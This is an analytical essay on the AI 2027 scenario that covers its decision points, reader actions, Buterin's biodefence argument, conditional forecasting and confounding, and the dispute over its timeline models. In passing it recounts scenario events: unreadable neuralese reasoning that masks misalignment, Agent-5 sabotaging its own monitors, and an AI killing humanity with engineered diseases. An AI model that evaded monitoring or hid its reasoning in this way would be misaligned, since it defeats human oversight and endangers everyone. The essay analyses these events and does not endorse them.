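*AI 2027* presents neuralese, a new way for OpenBrain's AI to think, as one of two algorithmic breakthroughs in March 2027. Until then, the company's models have reasoned by writing notes to themselves in English, which people can read. Neuralese lets a model pass its thoughts along as long lists of numbers, which could carry over a thousand times more information but are hard for people to interpret. How well such a method works depends on chance, or at least on nature, but OpenBrain's management and senior researchers decide whether to use it.

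This is the best of the three for a reader because *AI 2027* says what difference it would make. An explanatory box says that if the AIs that first automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The slowdown ending also gives a rough estimate of how much speed a company would lose. OpenBrain goes back to readable reasoning and builds Safer-1, which speeds up AI research 20 times, whereas Agent-4 could speed it up 70 times. A company in a close race would find it very hard to accept that loss alone, but the decision would be much easier if a rule made its rivals accept it too.

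In October, someone inside OpenBrain leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, an event the scenario covers in one sentence. Within a few paragraphs Congress has sent out subpoenas, foreign leaders are demanding a pause, and the government has set up the Oversight Committee. The leaker is the only individual without high office whose decision visibly changes the course of the story, but the scenario doesn't identify them or describe what would have happened if they had kept quiet. The White House was already nervous, so it might have stepped in anyway. If it hadn't, the decision about Agent-4 would have stayed with the company's leaders, who had found the safety team's case interesting but the evidence circumstantial. OpenBrain had made a leak less likely in May by sidelining or firing staff who sympathised with AI safety, for fear that they would talk.

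In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the President must choose in November whether to pause AI development. China is three months behind and offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to do so, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when they are winning, and he nods. A pause might have come too late, since Agent-5 is already running inside the company and working to sabotage the systems that monitor it. But *AI 2027* gives December as the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, and says that even then they could probably have pulled the plug if they had tried. By the story's own account, the President still had a real option, but the scenario has no branch in which he takes it.

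The scenario includes other choices. In February the President reads a memo with options as drastic as nationalising OpenBrain, and puts off any major action. In July the company releases a cheaper model to the public, although outside evaluators who have had it for a week think it is extremely dangerous.

So some events in *AI 2027* depend on decisions. Dai came to accept this during the conversation, and credited the scenario with "some hidden decision points". Her remaining complaint was that it explores only one branch from each, which is true except for the committee's vote.

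*AI 2027* seems inevitable largely because its writers kept asking what was most likely to happen next. An official who has a 70% chance of doing the usual thing therefore does it every time, and after enough such steps nobody seems to be choosing. The team made a related point when a reader wrote a rival scenario full of delays. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, none of them belongs in a story made of likely events, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66%. A crash is a chance event for almost everybody, whereas public unrest results from people deciding to act, yet the method leaves out both because each is individually unlikely.

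### What readers could do about it

One reader asked online what an average person should do if they accepted all the premises of *AI 2027*, and suggested they keep buying shares in Nvidia and the story's other winners, move to the United States, and tell people about the scenario so that politicians would push for the slowdown.

Readers who buy shares or move house are adapting to an outcome they take as given. A forecast can be useful to people who have no influence over what it predicts, as a weather forecast is to a farmer, so Huang and Dai's second premise is too strong as a general rule. But adapting does little good against extinction. In the race ending, the Dow Jones index passes one million in 2029, but shareholders die with everyone else the following year. For readers who believe in that ending, nearly all the value lies in changing the outcome, so the premise seems much more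 plausible in this case.

Of the three ideas, only telling people about the scenario might change it. To judge whether it would, the reader needs to know which decisions public pressure can influence, and when. The table lists what three kinds of reader might do before each of the four choices. These suggestions are based on the story's events and are not its authors' advice.

| Choice | Who holds it | A member of the public | An official | An AI researcher |
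|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting neuralese, March 2027 | OpenBrain's management and senior researchers | Very little, since the company decides in private | Propose a rule that AI reasoning stay readable | Make readable reasoning cheaper, or argue for it inside the company |
| Leaking the memo, October 2027 | One employee | Support legal protection for whistleblowers | Draft that protection, and a safe channel for reports | Stay in a position to see the evidence |
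| Slowing down, October 2027 | The ten-member committee | Protest, or call a member of Congress | Prepare a treaty before anyone needs it | Find stronger evidence than red flags |
| Accepting China's offer, November 2027 | The President | Make refusal costlier for him, since he ignores opinion polls | Have a way to check that both sides comply | Build the technology for those checks |

Nearly everything in the table has to happen before the date in the first column. October 2027, for example, is too late to start designing a treaty. This timing is perhaps the strongest support for Huang's complaint, because readers in 2025 had their own choices to make in 2025 and 2026, the years in which the scenario includes the least about anyone other than AI companies and the Chinese government. The chapter on late 2026 includes a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, but the main narrative omits that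 November's midterm elections, the only nationwide chance before the crisis for voters to change who sits in Congress.

A reader could also conclude from the story either that protest works or that it is hopeless. The public helps bring about the committee in October, may or may not influence the vote, and in November fails to persuade the President to negotiate, although most people want him to.

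The story gives researchers more guidance. When the crisis comes, OpenBrain has about ten people working on how to align superhuman AI, and in the slowdown ending it brings in several dozen more from outside. Someone deciding whether to train in that field can see roughly where she would fit. Huang's own case is harder. She works at an AI company, so she is much closer to decisions like OpenBrain's than most readers are, but no character in the story changes anything by studying the social effects of AI.

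Kokotajlo's team later published advice for readers in AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*. The post describes a world that could cope with very rapid AI progress, in which companies publish detailed safety cases, governments regularly interview the companies' top researchers, and nobody can use AI to seize power because others can see every request that a chief executive or president makes. The team tells people in government and AI companies to steer towards that world while they wait for detailed recommendations. For other professionals, the post lists careers, including policy research, technical safety work, journalism and information security, and names fellowships. The team suggests that everyone else join the public debate, talk to friends and family, or donate. It also asks readers to act with urgency but without certainty, and to avoid extreme, uncooperative actions.

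This list is sensible and answers Dai's question about what the authors want, but it doesn't connect the actions to the story. A reader can learn from it that information security and journalism are both useful, but not how to choose between them. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. The post could have estimated how much longer America's lead would have been without that theft, and so what a security engineer might contribute by preventing it.

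A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, replied to AI Futures Project that the list had left out activism. The volunteer had lobbied state and federal politicians while keeping an unrelated day job, and said their representative's office had told them that their calls and emails made it more aware of the risk. This is a more direct answer for the average person than anything in the original post. But it is one person's report, and a representative whose office is more aware of the risk may still vote the same way.

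### Defences that other people could build

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* leaves out a class of choices. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. He finds this inconsistent, because even in the pessimistic ending, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029.

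Buterin's main example is the 2030 attack, in which the AI secretly infects the world's cities with a dozen engineered diseases and kills nearly everyone. He estimates that better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by another 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles. That holds only near the top of the range, because a person with measles infects around 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. A tenfold cut would still leave each case causing more than one new case. A superintelligence could presumably also design a disease worse than measles.

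Buterin claims that a powerful AI might hold back if its attack had a good chance of even partly failing. He doesn't promise that humans would win, and he thinks a war fought with such weapons would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. He also admits that these measures don't cover every threat in the scenario, such as killer drones the size of mosquitoes.

The defences would also need to be run by people who don't take orders from the AI. Buterin lists three conditions: independent local authorities must control physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their systems at once, and it must not control what everyone reads and believes. He expects defenders to win against hacking in the long run, because developers with powerful AI could find the bugs in their own software before releasing it. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI systems that warn them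 of manipulation. If there isn't time to equip everybody, he would start with politicians, civil servants and some people in companies.

Buterin's argument is most vulnerable on timing. In the race ending, most senior officials rely on Agent-5 for advice by early 2028, so the defences would have to be in place and under independent control before then. Buterin expects AI to take longer to arrive than it does in the scenario, and says his case gets stronger the longer it takes.

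Even so, he adds choices that far more people can make, none of which requires a seat on OpenBrain's committee. A city can decide who supplies its police with technology, the owner of an office block can install air filters, and a software company can decide how carefully to check its code. Some of his advice also differs from what readers might take from *AI 2027*. He agrees that slowing down would be good, and favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware. But he doubts that a well-meaning person should join the leading company to help it win, because he thinks one dominant AI is itself the danger. He is also more worried than many safety advocates about restricting open-source AI. An engineer considering a job at the leading company would therefore choose differently depending on which view she believed.

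### When most readers have little influence

A forecaster could answer Huang and Dai by rejecting their first premise. Perhaps most readers can't find their decisions in the scenario because they won't have any that matter. If a few companies and two governments are going to decide the outcome within a year, mostly in secret, an honest scenario should show that, and a more encouraging one would mislead people.

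Harms comes close to this position. He writes that people who make predictions should generally tell the truth, and that the race future looks far more true to him than the slowdown. He also thinks it is very important not to assume that countries have to race. In his view, common knowledge of why racing is a bad strategy might allow people to stop, and documents like *AI 2027* help create that knowledge.

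The forecaster is surely right about honesty. If forecasters invented a role for ordinary citizens because readers like to feel useful, the citizens would waste their time, and some might neglect something that worked. Learning that one has little influence can also affect a decision. Someone who learns that a few dozen people inside AI companies will decide the matter could stop writing to newspapers and apply for a job where she would meet them, or give up on the problem and spend more time with her children.

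Even a little influence matters a great deal when the stakes are this high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 campaigners together raise the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point, and that a slowdown raises the chance of human survival by ten points. They would then raise the chance of survival by a tenth of a point, which in a population of eight billion is an expected eight million lives, or 80 per campaigner. Most campaigners would think that worth a few weekends of their time. But they would also need some reason to believe the campaign would help, since a clumsy one could make the government more secretive or more determined to race. An accurate scenario would be useful if it helped them judge whether a campaign would do good or harm.

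*AI 2027* describes a future in which hardly anyone outside the companies and governments changes the outcome. Outsiders may have been unable to change it, or they may never have tried because the scenario follows the likeliest event at each step. The story would be the same either way, so it isn't evidence that readers lack influence. To find out which explanation is right, somebody would have to change what the public or a minister does in 2026, keep everything else the same, and work out what follows.

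Kokotajlo's team may already have some rough evidence of this kind. Harms has encouraged Kokotajlo to go through his notes on the team's tabletop exercises and compile statistics on how the games ended. If nearly every game ended the same way whatever the players tried, the forecaster's reply would look much stronger.

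## Forecasts of what an action would change

An official who hears that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether acting would make it less likely. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why decision makers have made so little use of forecasts. Suppose the disaster is a major cyberattack by AI agents, and forecasters think the official is equally likely to tighten security rules or leave them alone. If tighter rules would cut the risk from 30% to 10%, the forecasters will report 20%. They will also report 20% if the risk is 20% with or without tighter rules.

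Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. They doubt agencies will start doing this on their own, and expect that someone senior will have to coordinate it.

A conditional forecast is a forecast of one event if another event or action occurs. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, from fp21, a think tank that wants to reform how America makes foreign policy, describes it as an if/then statement: if the United States intervenes in a certain way, one outcome will follow instead of another. A reader of *AI 2027* might want to know the chance that humans keep control of AI through 2030 if Congress requires companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and the chance if it doesn't.

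A conditional forecast can also assume something that no one can choose, such as an AI passing a particular test by 2030. Much of the work on AI uses assumptions like that.

### Conditional trees

An official would learn very little from the answers to most conditional questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find more informative ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

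Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. In about an hour, each interviewee estimated the probability of human extinction, then named an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. Assuming that event had happened, the interviewee named another for around 2050, and then usually a third. The researchers drew the answers as a tree, with a new estimate of extinction risk at each step. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions, and turned the ideas into 75 questions precise enough that later events could settle the answers.

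They scored each question by how far its answer would be expected to move somebody's estimate. If c is the event in the question and U is extinction, the score is

P(c) · D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) · D[P(U|not c), P(U)]

P(U|c) is the person's estimate of U if c happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new estimate q is from an old estimate p:

D[q, p] = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

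A question's score is zero when the person's estimate stays the same. McCaslin and colleagues then divide the score by the highest one possible for that person, which a question would earn if its answer settled whether extinction will happen.

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. This person saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, moving around or using their money. If that happened, the forecaster's extinction estimate would rise to 10%; if it didn't, the estimate would fall to about 0.05%. The question scores 25% of the maximum for this forecaster because the possible increase is so large, even though it is unlikely.

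McCaslin and colleagues call this score the value of information. It counts any change of belief, even one that doesn't change any choice, so it differs from the quantity economists use to judge decisions.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each one that passed this first round. A separate group of experts who were more worried about AI answered some of the same questions. On average, the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts estimated it at 16.8%.

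| Event | By | Superforecasters' average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not in their survey |
| AI stops many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No AI is both very capable and, by the available tests, aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
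| An AI passes the Turing test set in a well-known bet | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The Turing test question came from a forecasting website. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their own questions with ten popular ones from two such sites, and nine of theirs scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten. Among questions whose answers would be known by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The comparison slightly favors their questions, because most of the 13 had passed a filter based partly on quick scores from the same eight people, while the other ten were chosen for their popularity. One person's view could also decide a question's ranking. The 3.6% in the table is largely due to the forecaster who would jump from 0.1% to 10%, and most of the others would hardly have changed their estimates.

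An official could use these questions as triggers. For example, a government might agree now to reopen its AI policy within a month if AI systems ever shut a large part of some country's population out of elections or banking. But she can't tell from the questions what to do when that happens. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events in a tree to cause the changes in risk, and an event such as a million deaths is not a policy that an official could adopt or reject. They propose a separate stage in which forecasters predict how much each policy would reduce the risk and what it would cost.

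### The biological-risk study

A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study that did ask about policies. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters gave their views on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They estimated the risk that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under different safeguards.

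| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under one safeguard, AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary and make it harder for users to get around the models' restrictions. The other is a law in the major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders.

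If AI did give non-experts that ability, the safeguards would cut the yearly risk by about 0.85 percentage points. With at least 100,000 deaths in each epidemic, they would save an expected 850 or more lives a year, which a finance ministry could compare with the cost of the safeguards. This estimate is rough because the difference between two medians may not equal the median of the experts' own estimates of the difference. The 0.4% is also for both safeguards together, so a legislator who can act only on DNA orders would need a separate figure.

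Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An official consulting the table might then have concluded that the risk of an epidemic had risen fivefold.

Other forecasters didn't react that way. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median estimate was again 0.3%. This is some reason to doubt that people will revise their forecasts as far as they say they will. It doesn't prove that the earlier experts were wrong about how they would react, because these were different people and the question also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion.

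Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters about an experiment by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do in biology. The experiment randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and gave them eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So by mid-2025 AI had passed the written test but had not given novices much help in the laboratory, and an official would have needed to know whether test performance or practical help mattered more to the risk of an epidemic.

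When 65 of the forecasters returned and learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the case where a repeat with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. That gives a health ministry a sensible reason to pay for the repeat, but little guidance on how to respond to the result.

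### Forecasts about AI policy in 2026

Forecasters have been applying their methods to AI policy for a few years. In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting website, held a two-day workshop where its professional forecasters and outside experts assessed ways to reduce the risks from AI. Several projects in 2026 addressed parts of the same problem, but they mostly forecast what AI will do rather than the effects of policies.

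*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Respondents also gave forecasts for a scenario in which AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. A treasury could use these forecasts to plan its budget for that scenario, but they don't show which tax or training scheme would do the most good.

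The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting ran a competition that came closer to forecasting what an action would change. According to *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* (2026), the centre published forecasts on five AI topics, including autonomous weapons and jobs, and gave entrants a four-page template like the ones British officials use to advise ministers. It received 29 papers, each recommending what a particular leader should do. The organiser describes policy as two predictions, one of what the future is likely to be and one of how an intervention would change the odds. The centre's forecasters made the first prediction and left the second to the entrants.

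RAND and Metaculus have also published a joint method, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026). It starts with a set of scenarios and breaks each one into the forces behind it and the signs that it is happening. It then turns the signs into forecasting questions, keeps the most informative ones, and uses the answers to update the scenarios before each briefing for policymakers. This would help an official see which scenario she is in, but to compare two policies, she would need to add questions about what each would change.

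### When a treaty that works looks harmful

Adding those questions is difficult because forecasters can answer them correctly and still mislead the official. Treaties are an example, since *AI 2040*'s recommendation depends on what a treaty would achieve.

Suppose the danger from AI is visible half the time, perhaps because a model has caused a well-known accident. Governments are much more likely to sign a treaty when they can see it. The treaty cuts the risk of catastrophe whether or not the danger is visible.

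| | How often | Chance of a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger visible | 50% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Danger not visible | 50% | 20% | 4% | 6% |

Suppose there are 1,000 worlds like this, and governments sign the treaty in 500 of them. The danger is visible in 400 of those 500, and 80 of the 400 have a catastrophe. It is not visible in the other 100, and 4 of them have a catastrophe. In total, 84 of the 500 worlds with a treaty have a catastrophe, or 16.8%. In the 500 worlds without a treaty, the danger is visible in only 100, of which 30 have a catastrophe, and not visible in 400, of which 24 do. That makes 54 of 500, or 10.8%.

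So a perfectly informed forecaster would report a 16.8% risk if governments sign and 10.8% if they don't. Yet signing lowers the risk by six percentage points, since there would be 180 catastrophes if governments signed in none of the 1,000 worlds and 120 if they signed in all of them. An official reading the forecasts might wrongly conclude that signing raises the risk by six points.

The forecaster estimated what happens in scenarios that have a treaty, but the official needed to know what would happen if she signed one. Most scenarios with a treaty were already more dangerous before anyone signed it, a problem statisticians call confounding. In the same way, people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home, even though hospitals save lives.

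The two effects can also cancel out. If governments signed in 65% of the visible cases and 35% of the others, the forecaster would report a 14.4% risk with or without a treaty. A question about the treaty would then score zero on the measure that McCaslin and colleagues use, even though the treaty cuts the risk from 30% to 20% when the danger is visible and from 6% to 4% when it isn't. One of the website questions in their study, about restrictions on computing power, scored only 0.1% with the superforecasters, but that doesn't mean they expected restrictions to fail.

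The same problem affects forecasts about the Oversight Committee's vote in *AI 2027*. The committee is more likely to slow down when the evidence against Agent-4 is strong, which is also when humans are in the most trouble. A forecaster could therefore rate humans' chances as worse after a vote to slow down than after a vote to continue, even if slowing down always helps.

A risk can be forecast to be higher if an action is taken, even when the action doesn't raise the risk. The blogger Anders_H gave a hypothetical example in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015). The chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 1 in 3 if Hillary Clinton wins an election and 1 in 4 if Jeb Bush does, although the result has no effect on the risk. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, describes a real case from 2022. People on a forecasting site put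 the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and the site's other forecasts implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought the forecasters probably did expect a no-fly zone to cause escalation, but the same numbers would make sense if a no-fly zone were harmless and only showed that NATO's leaders were in an aggressive mood.

### What better questions can do

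In the treaty example, the simplest remedy is to ask about visible and hidden danger separately. The forecaster then reports 20% with the treaty and 30% without it for visible danger, and 4% with it and 6% without it for hidden danger, so the official can see that the treaty helps.

The biological-risk study limited confounding by fixing what AI could do before asking about safeguards. Governments are presumably more likely to demand checks on DNA orders once AI can help amateurs make viruses. Without that step, the checks might therefore have looked dangerous. Some confounding could remain, for example if governments act only after somebody attempts an attack.

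Splitting the question works in the example because there is only one confounder, and it is known. For a real treaty, forecasters would have to account for everything that affects both the chance of signing and the risk, such as how much the two countries trust each other or how close they are to superintelligence. They would also have to avoid splitting by anything the treaty changes. If a treaty works by making companies slow down, a forecaster who looks separately at worlds where they slow down and worlds where they don't will find that the treaty does very little. Dynomight considers this approach hard in general and sometimes impossible.

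Specifying dates in the question can also help. If the question is about a treaty signed in 2027 and a catastrophe in 2028 or later, forecasters can rule out that the catastrophe led to the treaty. But they still have to consider that an accident in 2026 could have made both more likely.

The timing of a forecast also matters. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long argued for using betting markets to guide policy, pointed out in 2013 that such markets go wrong when decision makers may know things that the bettors don't. If forecasters answer just before the treaty is signed and know everything the governments know, they can already see whether the danger is visible, so they learn nothing more from the signing. But officials have to prepare a treaty years in advance, when forecasters don't yet know most of this.

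Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, uses an example about two coins to argue that the problem would remain even if governments promised to do whatever the market favoured. Some of Hanson's readers had hoped that such a promise would solve it. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The market's organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader will pay more for B. If other people discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and she'll get her money back, while if they discover that it always lands heads, she'll receive $1.

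Hanson disagreed in the comments, saying that markets settle on the most profitable estimate and that decisions should use that estimate. Another commenter argued that the trader's incentive disappears once a coin is close to winning, so the market could still lead to a good choice even if some of its prices are wrong. Dynomight asked both commenters for a fuller argument, and still favours running more of these markets, as long as officials treat the results as one piece of evidence.

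Making some decisions at random is a more reliable fix. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the official does as she likes. On 20, she flips a coin to decide and the bets count. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on whether the danger is visible, bettors profit by forecasting the policy's effect. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) makes the related point that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward people for misreporting, whereas a partly random rule can reward honest reports. The chance of a random decision can be very small. In the discussion of *No, Futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, one proposal was to let the bets count only one time in a thousand and make them a thousand times bigger.

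Even one time in a thousand is too often to decide an arms treaty at random, and no parliament would agree to it. Hanson has suggested instead using bets that count only if an election is nearly tied, so that luck more or less decides the winner. A treaty that passes or fails by one vote might serve the same purpose, but such votes are rare, and a treaty that barely passes may work less well than one with broad support among legislators.

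Forecasters who aren't betting can say what effect they think a treaty would have if governments' decision to sign it didn't depend on how much danger they saw. In the example, the right answers are 12% with the treaty and 18% without. An official would find those figures far more useful than 16.8% and 10.8%, but no one could ever check them against events, because governments will either sign or not, and probably for reasons connected to the danger. The official would have to judge the forecasters by their reasoning and by their record on effects that can be measured.

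AI models now have a good record of forecasting what an action would change in economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans for studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's results vary), compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. The models also tended to give wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict.

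A labour ministry could reasonably ask such a model which of two retraining schemes would better help people who have lost their jobs to AI. Vivalt notes that officials often have no trial to rely on, so a forecast only has to be more accurate than their own guess to be useful. An AI treaty is much less like anything in those 36 papers, so a model's success in predicting the results of economic trials is only weak evidence that it could predict a treaty's effects.

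Governments could create better evidence for some smaller decisions about AI. If a new inspectorate can't visit every company in its first year, it could choose at random which to visit first, and ask forecasters beforehand how many fewer safety incidents those companies will have than the rest. This might work for the hundreds of firms that build products on AI models. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a single bad incident among them could distort the result.

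## Whether a detailed scenario is reliable enough to act on

Someone who acts on a scenario forecast relies on many claims at once. If a scenario has twelve independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all twelve happen is 0.9¹², or about 28%. The same calculation works for dependent steps if each 90% is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones happened.

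In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland said the *AI 2027* team had forced itself to predict exactly what goals its misaligned AI would have. He recalled giving that answer perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. If one step in a twelve-step story has a 15% chance and the others have 90% each, the whole story has a chance of about 5%. Lifland accepts that a specific story is less likely to be true than a vague one, because it gives other people something to dispute and build on.

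### Why detail persuades people

Adding a detail to a story often makes it more convincing but can never make it more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The feminist bank teller was chosen by 85% of them, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

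Professional forecasters also make the mistake of rating a detailed scenario as more likely than one of its parts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The analysts rated the combination more than three times as likely because an invasion would be a reason to suspend relations.

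In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky also proposed that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. They called this the simulation heuristic. In their best-known example, two travellers reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before he arrived. When they asked students who would be more upset, 96% said Mr Tees, presumably because it is easier to imagine him catching his plane.

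That example is about regret, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts. In a more relevant experiment, also from 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter gave some householders in Arizona facts about cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. When a company later offered the service, 47% of those who had imagined it subscribed, compared with about 20% of those given only the facts.

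A reader who finishes *AI 2027* has spent an hour or more imagining one future and probably no time on most of the others. Counting can help the reader avoid overrating that future. Tversky and Kahneman found that fewer people committed the conjunction fallacy when asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A reader could similarly ask how many of 100 futures include an AI takeover, and then how many of those include a secret bargain between American and Chinese AIs.

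### When the exact path doesn't matter

Forecasters can reply that nobody has to bet on an exact path. What matters for a decision is the combined probability of all the futures in which the same option is best. Suppose eight of the twelve steps could go differently without changing what the reader should do. Only the other four matter, and the chance that all four happen is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Other stories may call for the same action, which would raise the figure further. (This is also why a sceptic can't refute a forecast just by splitting it into many steps and multiplying. The sum leaves out every other route to the same result.)

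The reply works well for the race ending of *AI 2027*. In the interview, Lifland called the outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs are running everything and people defer to them. The team chose a biological weapon because the story needed some mechanism, so a legislator deciding whether to require tests for misalignment doesn't need to know which weapon an AI would use. But the choice of weapon matters to a city deciding whether to install the air filters Buterin recommends, because filters would do nothing against drones.

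The reply also fails when all the futures in the class share a doubtful step. In every version of *AI 2027*, AI automates AI research, and this quickly leads to superintelligence. If a reader gives the second step a 50% chance, the whole class can be at most 50% likely, however many alternative weapons and treaties it includes.

Even when the reply is sound, the reader still needs a probability for the class, which a story can't provide. *AI 2027* includes estimated dates for milestones, so a reader deciding whether to rely on it has to look at where those dates came from.

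### The dispute over the timeline models

The *AI 2027* team published two models of when the superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal read the code and published a long critique of both models.

The simpler model starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon was 15 minutes at the start of the simulation. The modellers projected it forward until it reached the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. One modeller put that level at tasks of six weeks, and another at tasks of ten years.

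They gave about 40% of the probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, however short it is at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved later, to 2035.

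titotal acknowledged that an approximation can break down eventually and still be useful for a few years. But METR had only 11 data points, and two curves fitted them about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon while the other gave a few months. titotal also found that the more elaborate model never used a curve that its write-up had fitted to test scores, because the modellers had entered their own estimates instead. A graph that the team had shared online as the forecast didn't come from either model.

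Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, acknowledged several of the errors, promised to fix the graph, dropped one of the arguments for the accelerating curve and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But he maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He already had an updated version of the models, with medians of 2029 and 2030 and a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He thought this was still the "least bad" timelines model anyone had published, and that publishing it let other people improve on it. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly move the team's median, but later edited his reply to say that it plausibly would.

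In 2026 Lifland told AXRP that the timelines model had mainly been an explanation of the team's reasoning. The team finished it late, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Because the story's date never depended on the code, titotal's critique is less damaging to the story, but the simulations are also no longer a reason to trust the date. Readers have to rely instead on the judgement of a few people with good forecasting records, which is some evidence for the date, but weaker evidence than a well-tested model would provide.

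### Basing a life decision on a flawed model

The critic titotal objected most to people taking "shoddy toy models" seriously and basing life decisions on them, which titotal had seen happen with *AI 2027*. The critique recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI and warns against actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

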